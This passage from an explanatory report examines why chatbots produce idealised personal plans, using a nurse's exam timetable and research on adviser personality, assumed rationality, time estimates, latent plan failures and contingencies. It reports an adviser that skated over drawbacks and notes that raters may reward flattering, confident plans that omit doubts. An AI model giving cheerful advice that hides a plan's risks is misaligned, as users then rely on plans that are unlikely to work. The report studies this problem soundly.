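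In one part of the study, 31 participants each used two versions of the adviser. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious.

| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser, out of 7 | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.58 | 5.27 |
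| Trust in its knowledge of the stock, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.96 |

Participants made worse choices with the extroverted adviser but were more willing to use it. They also felt more comfortable relying on it when both advisers had recorded the participants' preferences correctly (5.24, compared with 4.71). The differences in satisfaction and in trust in the adviser's knowledge were small enough to be due to chance.

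The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced view. A similarly cheerful study plan could describe how much the nurse will have covered by week six but leave out what to do if a child is ill. If raters like confident, positive advice, as they may like flattery, preference training could reward idealised plans without anyone intending it.

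The evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse. With 31 people ranking four companies each, the difference between 0.12 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance, and Takayanagi and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. The adviser was also a small model, and larger models may stay factually accurate with any personality.

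In the other part of the study, 29 participants compared an adviser that used their stated preferences with one that didn't. Their rankings correlated more strongly with the expert's when they used the personalised adviser (0.31) than when they used the other (0.11). But they gave the two advisers almost the same score for understanding their needs, 5.72 for the personalised one and 5.76 for the other. When the personalised adviser had recorded most of a participant's preferences wrongly, the correlation fell to −0.23, lower than with no personalisation.

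These participants were role-playing, and people may notice more when the money and preferences are their own. But if users can't tell whether an adviser has considered their needs, their ratings give a developer little reason to train a model to consider them.

### Judging a plan by its results

One response is to collect ratings after the rater has seen what happened. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated outcomes for this. It proves that, under its assumptions about how people choose, ratings come arbitrarily close to the true value of the advice if raters can see far enough ahead. For the nurse's plan, the simulation would need to cover at least seven weeks and show believably how a tired parent behaves in week four.

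Measuring real outcomes avoids that problem but costs more. Planorama's user study cost $4,000 for tasks that took at most three minutes each. Balepur and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes only for selected cases, teaching raters to avoid shallow cues, and asking experts to judge the rest. But those experts may disagree about whether a plan suits somebody, as in the exercise studies.

Developers could test whether their reward models favour generic plans by using a method from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models. The paper includes instructions for making an answer vaguer, so that it touches on many topics in little detail, and for then turning the vague answer into a more precise one of about the same length that goes deeper into the most relevant topic. A developer could create both versions of a study plan and check whether the reward model scores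 a brief survey of the whole syllabus above a plan that covers statistics in depth. Because the two versions are about the same length, a bias towards long or short answers should not affect the result.

People's preferences would matter even if developers could easily measure outcomes. Balepur and colleagues warn that training models only on what helps people could produce paternalistic advice. Their participants had three minutes, a prize for the best performers and little reason to abandon a plan they disliked. The nurse has seven weeks and is probably more likely to give up on a timetable she dislikes, so her preference is some evidence of whether the plan will work.

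## What the model assumes about the person

A study timetable is partly a forecast of how someone will behave. One that puts statistics at nine on Thursday evening works only if the nurse gets the children to bed on time and then, though tired, studies a topic she has already failed. A model that overestimated how rational, punctual and motivated people are would write idealised plans even if it had her full shift schedule. Researchers have directly tested whether models overestimate people's rationality. The evidence on punctuality and motivation is less direct, and it is mixed.

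### Predicting what people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They checked the predictions against real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The classic rule for a rational choice is to take the gamble with the highest expected value:

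$$\text{expected value} = \sum_i p_i \times r_i$$

Here p is the chance of each outcome and r is what it pays. Suppose someone can choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The expected values are $4 and $5, so the rule selects the gamble, although a person might well prefer the certain $4.

The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with this rule and with people's choices. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

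| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's own choices | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o wrongly predicted that people would nearly always follow the rule. Reasoning before answering seems to have caused much of this error. When GPT-4 Turbo answered without reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices. Working through the sums made its predictions far more rational but barely improved their accuracy.

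The results were similar when the models had to predict what proportion of people would choose each gamble. This suggests the gap doesn't come only from comparing a single prediction, which has to pick one gamble, with a group that can split 60 to 40. GPT-4o could also predict less rational behaviour. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions moved closer to what people had chosen.

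### Why the assumption can go unnoticed

People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues used a second psychology experiment, in which participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than giving up one. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes rational choice, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'.

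A rater in preference training may see nothing odd in a timetable that needs perfect discipline, because the rater, like the model, expects the person to follow it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this expectation may also come from the training text, because editing removes mistakes from books and articles and makes people look more logical than they are. They tested neither explanation.

The same assumption could lead a chatbot to misread what the nurse says about herself. If she mentions that she kept skipping statistics last year, the chatbot might take this as a rational choice to focus on topics she thought mattered more. But she may have been avoiding statistics because she found it hard, in which case she needs shorter and easier sessions on it, not fewer.

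### Newer models and strategic games

All five models date from 2024 and have successors, so their scores are out of date. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. As models became more advanced, their answers about preferences became more like people's, but the most advanced models' answers about beliefs were often rational. How often a tired parent will study is a question about beliefs, though the study tested the models' own judgements and not their predictions of what someone else will do.

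*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. In one common game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Models guess closer to 0 than people do.

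Other games don't fit the pattern. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying whatever the other does, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo's explanation is that models reproduce textbook solutions, but the textbook solution to that game is to betray. Many of these studies also used old models. A model that plays a game rationally may still expect a user to be disorganised.

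The gambling games matter more when a developer uses one model to play the user while testing or training another. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o make the gambling choices as if it were a participant, and its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected value rule. A simulated nurse who behaved like that might attend all 35 of her sessions, so an idealised timetable would get a perfect score. Training on real people's answers can reduce the problem. In a study Teo cites, this made a model's answers 36% more aligned with the spread of human responses.

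### The planning fallacy in people

People are also too optimistic about themselves. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. According to the summary of this research in *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people imagine the current task going to plan and set aside how earlier plans went. They give a lot of weight to what they intend to do now and little to what will determine whether they do it. In the studies reported in *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), observers who had information about someone else's task relied more on past experience than that person did and predicted later finishing times.

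The usual remedy is to take the *outside view*, which means treating the task as one of a group of similar tasks and asking how those turned out. For the nurse, the simplest group is her own last attempt:

$$\text{likely sessions} = \text{planned sessions} \times \frac{\text{sessions done last time}}{\text{sessions planned last time}}$$

Suppose she planned five sessions a week last year and managed three. Of the 35 sessions in her new plan, she can expect to do 21 (35 × 3/5). At three a week, all 35 would take nearly 12 weeks, and she has seven. She can then choose which topics to drop, or find out whether she can take the exam later. A chatbot could get these figures by asking how her last study plan went, and she might mention the failed statistics paper in her answer.

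One past attempt is weak evidence, since last year may have been unusual. Other nurses who retook the exam would provide more cases, but they may have worked different shifts and had no children.

### Observers without a track record

People predicting someone else's behaviour don't always take the outside view either. Chen and colleagues studied Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the market price is the estimated probability of "yes". Some users open markets about themselves, such as whether they will go to the gym three times in a week. In 6,150 such markets, "yes" happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For markets on external events such as elections, the gap was 0.9 points.

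The effect is modest, since the two kinds of market differed by only 2.2 points when the researchers compared markets at the same price. Manifold users may also be unlike most people with a goal. The error didn't come from goal-setters inflating the opening price, because nearly all of the markets opened at the default of 50%. On the first day, other traders lowered the prices of outside events towards the usual rate for such events, but they hardly moved the prices of personal goals. The correction came late, and the person with the goal supplied 38% of the trading that moved the price towards the eventual result, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

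Chen and colleagues suggest that a stranger who knows someone's goal but little about their habits has no obvious group of past cases to compare the goal with. A chatbot that gets a one-line planning request is in much the same position. It may have information about how often people in general finish what they start, but it has no way to determine whether this person usually does.

Applying the same correction to everyone would probably not help much. When the researchers adjusted prices using the errors in earlier markets, later forecasts improved by only 1.5%, because the prices had mainly failed to separate the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't. Similarly, telling a chatbot to add a fifth to every estimate would give someone who always keeps to a timetable time they don't need, and give the nurse too little.

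### How well models estimate time

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they might inherit the planning fallacy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the planning fallacy, and found every bias in at least some of the models. However, the tests used management decisions and checked whether a model's answer changed with the way the problem was set up. They had no real completion times to compare the answers with.

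Studies with measured times have mostly found the opposite error. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program, and then timed the models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) did the same with newer models working as agents on 222 longer tasks.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' estimates of how long human work takes with experts' recorded times on computer security challenges. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* compares Claude's estimates with the time developers logged on 1,000 software tasks.

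| Whose time | Model | Estimate compared with the measured time |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, on short tasks | GPT-5 | 6.1 times as long |
| | GPT-4o | 3.6 times as long |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0.78 times as long |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 0.55 times as long |
| The model's own, as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 3 times as long |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 times as long |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 times as long |
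| Security experts' | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | Consistently too long |
| Software developers' | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too long for short tasks, too short for long ones |

Garikaparthi summarises the results as a four- to seven-fold overestimate, but that is roughly true only of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The two small open models typically underestimated. A model has no internal clock and no information about the hardware its speed depends on, so it isn't surprising that its estimates of its own running time are poor, and those estimates have no bearing on how long the nurse will take.

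The estimates of human work are more relevant and fairly good. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, close to the developers' 0.50, although the developers knew the code and Claude saw only each task's title and description. Estimates for a single task are still rough. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, in a sample of only 34. An error of a factor of two could mean that the nurse needs 70 sessions instead of 35.

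Claude's underestimates of long tasks resemble the planning fallacy, but they could come from a lack of information instead. A forecaster with little information does best to stay near the average, as in Castro and colleagues' formula for an AI that has only a vague message, so its estimates will be too low for tasks that turn out to be long. If the nurse needs more time than most people because of statistics, and the chatbot has no information about the failed paper, its estimate will be too low even without optimism.

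These studies concern professional tasks with a clear end. No published study appears to have compared a chatbot's forecast with the time a user took to carry out a personal plan. Such a forecast also depends on how often the person works, not just on how many hours the work takes. A model could correctly estimate that a topic takes ten hours and still be wrong by a month about when the nurse finishes it, because it didn't account for the evenings when she doesn't study.

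### How confident models are of success

A model can overestimate how long a task will take and still overestimate its own chance of succeeding. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming problems. Every model overestimated how many it would solve.

The researchers then gave the models a track record to learn from. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, choosing problems so that it could solve about half. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved the problem and cost it $1 if it failed, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the model's input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Even the models that became more cautious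 predicted too many successes, so a chatbot that has been told about the nurse's three sessions a week might give that information too little weight.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, come closer to personal plans. They wrote 60 short scenarios, including some about study, health and everyday life, and asked 16 models for the chance of a good outcome ("passes the exam") and, separately, of the bad one ("does not pass the exam"). They scored each pair of answers as:

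$$\text{skew} = P(\text{good}) - (100 - P(\text{bad}))$$

A model that gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing gets a score of 10. Cho and Koshiyama treat a positive score as optimism, and 14 of the 16 models scored above zero. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This conclusion is too strong. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping them does not change it. A model that put passing at 50% and failing at 60% would also score 10, while one that said 90% and 10% would score 0 however poor the person's chances were. A positive score means that the two estimates add up to more than 100%, perhaps because the model overestimates whichever outcome the question names. In practice, that could still favour good news, since someone who wants a study plan is more likely to ask about passing than failing.

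When a scenario stated the success rate, every model repeated it correctly, so a user can expect a chatbot to pick up a figure from past attempts. But weighing that figure against a hopeful description of the person is harder than repeating it. In this experiment, adding one encouraging sentence, such as a mention of relevant experience, raised the estimates of the two models tested by 13 to 15 points, and one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. If the nurse writes that she is determined this time, the forecast may rise by more than her determination justifies.

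### Encouragement and doubts about the goal

The nurse asks how to study, not whether seven weeks is enough. A chatbot can answer her question by praising her goal and fitting 35 sessions into the calendar, without mentioning any doubt about the seven weeks. She then has the chatbot's plan itself as her evidence that the timetable is feasible.

Such replies may come from a tendency to please the user. Cho and Koshiyama tested for this by describing the same scenario as being about "a person", "you" or "your friend". The estimates of the two models they tested changed by less than two points, so these models didn't raise the odds to flatter the user. But they asked the models directly for a probability, and a model that gives an uninflated estimate when asked could still leave it out of an optimistic plan.

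The Manifold results suggest that over-optimism doesn't require politeness. Prices were too high even though traders lost play money when they overrated somebody. The overpricing also didn't depend on whether traders had interacted with the person before, as it might have if they were being kind to friends. But markets on things the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, weren't overpriced, as one would expect if traders were hoping for the best. Missing information and wishful thinking may both play a part.

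There is a good argument for encouragement, which is that a plan can't work for someone who never starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask for a study plan:

| Reply | People who start | Share of starters who pass | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging, with a realistic timetable | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Encouraging, with a realistic timetable | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Encouraging, with an idealised timetable | 80 | 20% | 16 |

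In this example, encouragement produces 12 extra passes if the timetable is realistic, but an idealised timetable more than cancels the gain. People who start only because they were encouraged might be less likely to pass than the others, which would reduce the benefit. Those who fail will have spent weeks of evenings studying and paid an exam fee.

What the chatbot praises may matter too. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people put less effort into an intention after others had noticed it, because the recognition made them feel they had already reached the goal. Praise for deciding to retake the exam might have this effect on the nurse, while praise for finishing the first week of statistics would at least come after some work. The chatbot could also tell her, in the same reply, that she has a real chance of passing if she puts statistics first and that last year's record points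 to 21 sessions, not 35.

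## Missing steps and missing failure paths

Suppose the nurse gets a timetable that fits around her shifts, and she attends every session. In week six she tries to book the exam and finds that registration closed a month ago. The plan left out the registration step, and nothing during her studying would have alerted her to the omission.

This is a *latent failure*, an error that doesn't stop any step of a plan but spoils the result later. If the plan had put a session during a late shift, she would have noticed the clash and moved the session. Here every step seems to go well, so she has no reason to look for a problem.

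### What a plan can leave out

An *omitted precondition* is something that must be true before a step can work, such as being registered before sitting the exam. An *unnoticed side effect* is a change caused by one step that harms a later one. If the nurse studies until midnight on Sunday, she may be too tired to take anything in on Monday. A plan can also have *neglected work after the goal*, such as sending her employer the exam certificate so that her pay goes up. A *missing contingency* is a problem the plan doesn't cover, such as a child being ill for a week.

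A missing contingency does harm only if something goes wrong. The other omissions can spoil the result even if she has seven perfect weeks, so spare sessions won't fix them.

### Why written instructions leave things out

People writing instructions leave out what they expect readers to know already, so a recipe seldom mentions opening the fridge. Researchers call the tendency to leave obvious things out of text *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", so a model trained on that text may learn that murder is more common than breathing. Similarly, a college that registers its own students for exams might publish a study guide that never mentions registration.

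Instructions also tend to describe the attempt that worked. Someone who passed an exam while working full time is probably more likely to post their timetable online than someone who gave up in week three.

Even when writers mention dangers, they may keep them separate from the steps. The how-to website wikiHow lists warnings and tips separately, and only some of its tutorials have any. For example, its warning for removing ink from fabric is to blot the stain and never rub it. *PARADISE* (Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin, 2024) gave models a goal without the steps and asked which of four warnings belonged to it. GPT-4 chose correctly 86% of the time and people 94%. Even an old model could therefore recognise most warnings, though recognising a warning in a list is easier than including it in a plan without being prompted.

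It's less clear that success stories in the training text make models too optimistic. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that they do, because scientific journals publish more successes than failures. It proposes testing this by having models predict the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but does not report running the test. People can be too optimistic even without reading mostly success stories, as in the planning fallacy.

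### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

Latent failures in a study plan are hard to count because that would mean following people until the exam. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) counted them in cooking plans instead, using a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The researchers took 100 dishes from wikiHow and another how-to site and asked six models to write each dish as a list of actions for a robot.

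Every action in the kitchen has preconditions and effects. For example, to wash a bowl, the robot must be holding it and the water must be running, and afterwards the bowl is clean. A program checks the plan line by line and records an *immediate failure* whenever a precondition doesn't hold. After the last line, it checks the kitchen for *latent failures*, such as contaminated food or a stove that is still on.

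The researchers' main example is a meal of chicken and salad:

1. The robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, and the program marks the board as contaminated.
2. The robot cooks the chicken, which makes the chicken safe but leaves the board as it was.
3. The robot chops vegetables on the same board, and the contamination spreads to them.
4. The robot serves the raw vegetables as a salad.

Each action is possible when the robot reaches it, so nothing interrupts the plan. Washing the board before step 3 would have prevented the problem, but washing it afterwards would not make the salad safe. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure like this *irreversible*. Forgetting to salt a soup is reversible, because the cook can add salt later.

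The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote error-free plans for only 17 of the 100 dishes. Between 29% and 56% of each model's plans had at least one latent failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, 28 of the 29 plans with latent failures had an irreversible one, compared with 24 of 56 for GPT-5.4.

In *SIMMER*, the most common latent failure was losing track of how contamination spreads, an unnoticed side effect. Models also omitted preconditions that recipes rarely mention, such as washing dirty eggshells before cracking them, and left the oven on after the food was ready. But the kitchen has no power cuts or missing ingredients, so *SIMMER* can't show whether models plan for things going wrong.

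In the puzzles in *seqBench* (2025), models also often left out essential steps, such as collecting a key they would need. They seldom invented rooms or facts.

### Two ways to catch the errors

Lu and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. In the checklist method, the model drafts a plan and then gets it back with a list of things to check, including raw meat, heat sources and missing steps. It then writes a corrected plan.

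In the simulation method, called counterfactual foresight, the model checks each step before committing to it. It works out what the robot is holding and which appliances are on, predicts what the step would change, looks for hazards and revises the step if it finds a problem. For one dish, GPT-5.4's original plan had the robot handle raw bacon and then touch the bread with unwashed hands. The plan made with simulation had the robot handle the bread first.

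| Model | Error-free plans: original | With checklist | With simulation | Plans with latent failures: original | With checklist | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 35% | 54% | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 44% | 52% | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 24% | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 2% | 26% | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 46% | 39% | 37% |
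| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 52% | 46% | 43% |

Simulation cut the average number of latent failures per plan by 72% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% for GPT-5.4. The checklist did about as well for both models, cutting Claude's latent failures by about 75%. Lu and colleagues conclude that simulation works much better than the checklist, which is true of immediate failures but not of latent failures in these two models.

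The comparison also favours simulation because GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort for its original plans and high effort for simulation, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only for simulation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from simulation itself.

Both prompts also named the hazards the program would look for. The simulation prompt, for example, asked about using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. When GPT-5.4 had to keep track of the kitchen but got no safety questions, its latent failures stayed at about 1.1 per plan. With only the safety questions, they fell to 0.55. The experiment is therefore better evidence that strong models can apply a warning than that they can discover a hazard for themselves.

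When GPT-5.4 learned the result of each cooking action before choosing the next, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. Nothing signalled that a board had become contaminated, and the extra actions created more chances for something to go wrong. Similarly, the nurse following her study plan finds out straight away about a clash with a shift, but not about the registration deadline.

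### From action lists to plans for people

We can't assume these failure rates apply to ordinary recipes or study plans. The most common immediate failures came from the robot's physical limits. It can hold only one object, so a plan fails if it has the robot pick up an egg while holding a bowl, which a human cook would do without thinking. The models also had to write their plans, which averaged about 27 actions per dish, in an unfamiliar notation. A model that makes mistakes in the notation might still write a good recipe.

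A human reader can also fill gaps. An experienced cook will wash the board whether or not the recipe mentions it, and a nurse who has registered herself for exams before will probably remember to do so again. A beginner can't supply a step they have never heard of, so an omission that is harmless to an experienced reader can ruin a beginner's plan.

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested instructions written in ordinary prose. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages and kept 7,000 for the test. They gave a model a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. An AI judge then compared the model's answer with the original procedure and looked for a *critical failure*, an omission or other error that would prevent the person from reaching the goal.

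One goal was to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the original procedure, the seller notifies the other owners and waits 30 days in case they want to buy the share. A model's version went straight from the notification to the sale. As with the nurse's registration, the instructions read smoothly despite the missing step.

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, avoided critical failures in 38.5% of its answers, and in 48.6% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for avoiding them. Larger models generally did better. But the test fixed the number of steps and allowed only one short sentence for each, which left little room for warnings. A chatbot without these limits may omit less.

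Models also learned to make instructions look right before they learned to make them work. In five training runs, formatting errors such as repeated steps fell early and then levelled off, while the number of procedures without critical failures kept rising.

Human raters can miss the difference between a complete plan and one with missing steps. In early trials by Chang and colleagues, some raters overlooked "indisputable failures masked by coherent surface form", while others marked any departure from the original as critical. Agreement between raters was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.59 after the researchers improved the training and selected the best raters. Raters in preference training who had no original to compare with could easily reward a tidy plan with a step missing.

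### Reviewing a plan against known mistakes

A chatbot could review a study plan before the nurse sees it, but a general instruction to find problems may not help much. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the reviewing model a list of mistakes from earlier plans. To make the list, they had an AI agent attempt a set of research questions three times each. When the agent answered a question correctly on only some attempts, a language model compared the attempts and identified the planning mistakes behind the failures.

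The final list had three types of mistake: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. On new tasks, the agent wrote a plan, compared it with the list and revised it before acting. It could also make a new plan partway through and review it the same way. In one case the agent planned to retrieve an image from an archived website. The review showed that its tools could not fetch images, so the agent read the page's source code instead and found the answer.

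On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the agent's score with GPT-4.1 rose from 46.1% to 58.2%, while its cost rose by about 18%. Without the list of mistakes, the agent scored 50.3%. As in *SIMMER*, the reviewer did better when it had specific problems to look for.

A list for study plans would have to come from people who followed plans and either passed or failed, and chatbot developers seldom learn those results. Until they do, an experienced teacher could write one. It might include whether the person has registered, which topics they failed before and when they will do practice papers. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their methods on plans that people then carried out.

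The reviewer would also need to limit what it adds, because the nurse might stop reading a study timetable if every flagged error added a paragraph. In *PreFlect*, the reviewer flagged 74% of plans as having a critical error.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

People can review their own plans with a similar technique, the *premortem*. A team imagines that its project has already failed, each member writes down reasons why, and the team uses those reasons to improve the plan. Gary Klein, who described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, gives the example of a research team that remembered an upcoming company review only during its premortem. Nobody had mentioned the review in a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the schedule left too little time to prepare for it.

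The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in the original experiment gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. He also describes a more encouraging study of 101 programme managers and engineers. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to their plans.

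The results are less promising for personal goals. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four experiments, including one with 615 people who had set themselves a health goal. Premortems made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but no more likely to act to improve their results. They also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. In a premortem, the nurse might mention a sick child but leave out her habit of avoiding statistics.

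Listing reasons for failure doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared 481 US lawyers' predictions about their own cases with the outcomes. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who had to list reasons they might miss their goals predicted no better. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) gave language models a prompt that included a premortem and found no significant improvement in their forecasts.

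People can also find a problem without changing the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. Each team came up with about 18 reasons the project might fail and nearly as many solutions. Too much complexity was a common worry, but few teams simplified their games.

A chatbot might avoid some of these problems by asking the nurse for one reason the plan might fail that is within her control and one that is outside it, then changing the timetable to address each. None of these studies tested a premortem on a chatbot's plan for a person, so this is only a reasonable guess.

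### Planning for a missed week

Take the earlier plan of 35 sessions over seven weeks, with five sessions and one spare slot each week. The nurse completes ten sessions in the first two weeks, then loses all of week three because a child is ill. She has 25 sessions left and only 24 slots, so even using every spare slot won't be enough. If each slot still has a 90% chance of going ahead, her prospects depend on how much work she drops:

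| Sessions dropped | Sessions left for 24 slots | Chance of completing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 1 | 24 | 8% |
| 3 | 22 | 56% |
| 5 | 20 | 91% |

The plan could include a contingency for this: "If you have done fewer than two sessions by Sunday evening, drop the five remaining sessions that matter least for your marks. Keep all the statistics sessions, and return to the normal timetable on Monday. If you lose a second week, move the exam."

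The *trigger* is fewer than two sessions by Sunday evening. She can check this by counting, whereas "if you fall behind" would let her put off the decision until week six. The *fallback* specifies which work to drop, so she doesn't try to fit ten sessions into the next week. Coaches use a similar if-then form to help people act on their intentions.

The last sentence is a *stopping rule*, which sets the point at which she gives up on the current plan. If she loses week four as well, she will have 20 sessions left and at most 18 slots. But the rule is useful only while she can still move the exam. If the exam board needs three weeks' notice, a rule that takes effect in week six is a latent failure, so the chatbot needs to find out the deadline for moving the exam before it writes the rule.

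Having a backup plan may also weaken the nurse's effort. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal* describes this as a risk for goals that depend on effort, but not for those that depend on luck or innate skill. One of the researchers suggests doing everything you can to reach the main goal before making a backup plan. The nurse can't wait that long if the exam board has a deadline, but she could put the deadline in her calendar now and leave the details of a later exam until she needs them.

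### The cost of more branches

The nurse needs only three instructions, because what she should do depends on whether she has lost no weeks, one week, or more. If each of the seven weeks can either go ahead or be lost, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways the plan could turn out, and a separate timetable for each would be useless.

Every extra branch also takes effort to read and remember. One of Wang and Liu's participants sometimes wanted to reduce a whole plan to two steps. A branch is worth including if its expected benefit is greater than this cost:

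$$\text{net value} = P(\text{problem}) \times \text{benefit of the fallback} - \text{cost of including it}$$

The table uses invented numbers on the same scale as the earlier examples, with a cost of 0.2 for each branch.

| Problem | Chance | Benefit of the fallback | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse loses a week | 50% | 4 | +1.8 |
| Her laptop breaks | 2% | 3 | −0.14 |
| Hard exercise damages a user's sight | 1% | 100 | +0.8 |

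The branch for a lost week improves the plan by 1.8, but ten branches like the one for a broken laptop would worsen it by 1.4, leaving it only slightly better than a plan with no contingencies.

The nurse can go back to the chatbot if something unlikely happens. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) similarly recommends that software agents have fallbacks in their plans for failures that developers can anticipate, and make a new plan for the rest. She may not need a completely new plan. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) found that repairing the affected part of a disrupted travel itinerary changed less than planning the whole trip again. If her laptop breaks, she could ask the chatbot to change only that week's sessions.

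The exercise plan for the man with diabetic eye disease has to include, from the start, a warning to stop and get medical help if his vision changes, even though he will probably never need it.

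## Checking plans against real constraints with tools

The traveller who landed at 10 pm got a Yellowstone plan written for a daytime arrival. A program could catch this error by comparing the two times. Many chatbots can now look up flights, prices, opening hours and routes, which gives them facts the user never typed. The errors that remain are easiest to see in travel planning, because a program with the same records can check whether a trip is possible.

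### Handing the search to a solver

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days in the United States. An agent could search almost four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Its plan had to meet the conditions in the request, such as a budget or a room that allows pets, and follow common sense, such as not repeating a restaurant. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so every trip was possible. The best agent, which used GPT-4-Turbo, met all these requirements on 0.6% of requests.

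That result is now history. OpenAI's o1-preview, a later model that reasons before it answers, reached 10% when it received all the necessary records in advance. A much larger gain came from giving the search to a different kind of program. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had a language model translate each request into formal conditions for a *solver*, a program that either finds a combination meeting every condition or proves that there isn't one. Their method has four steps:

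1. The language model writes out the conditions in words. For a three-day trip to one city, the first journey must be on day one and the last on day three.
2. It turns each condition into code, including the searches for flights, hotels and attractions.
3. The solver looks for a combination that meets every condition.
4. If none exists, the solver lists the conditions that conflict. The language model then looks up alternatives and suggests a change, which the user can accept, reject or replace with another.

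In one example, the solver reported a problem with the first flight. The language model found that there were no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, searched for cities that did have a flight, and suggested one of them.

The nurse's study plan could go through the same steps. After the lost week, she has 25 sessions to fit into 24 slots. If x is 1 for a slot with a session in it and 0 for an empty slot, the conditions are:

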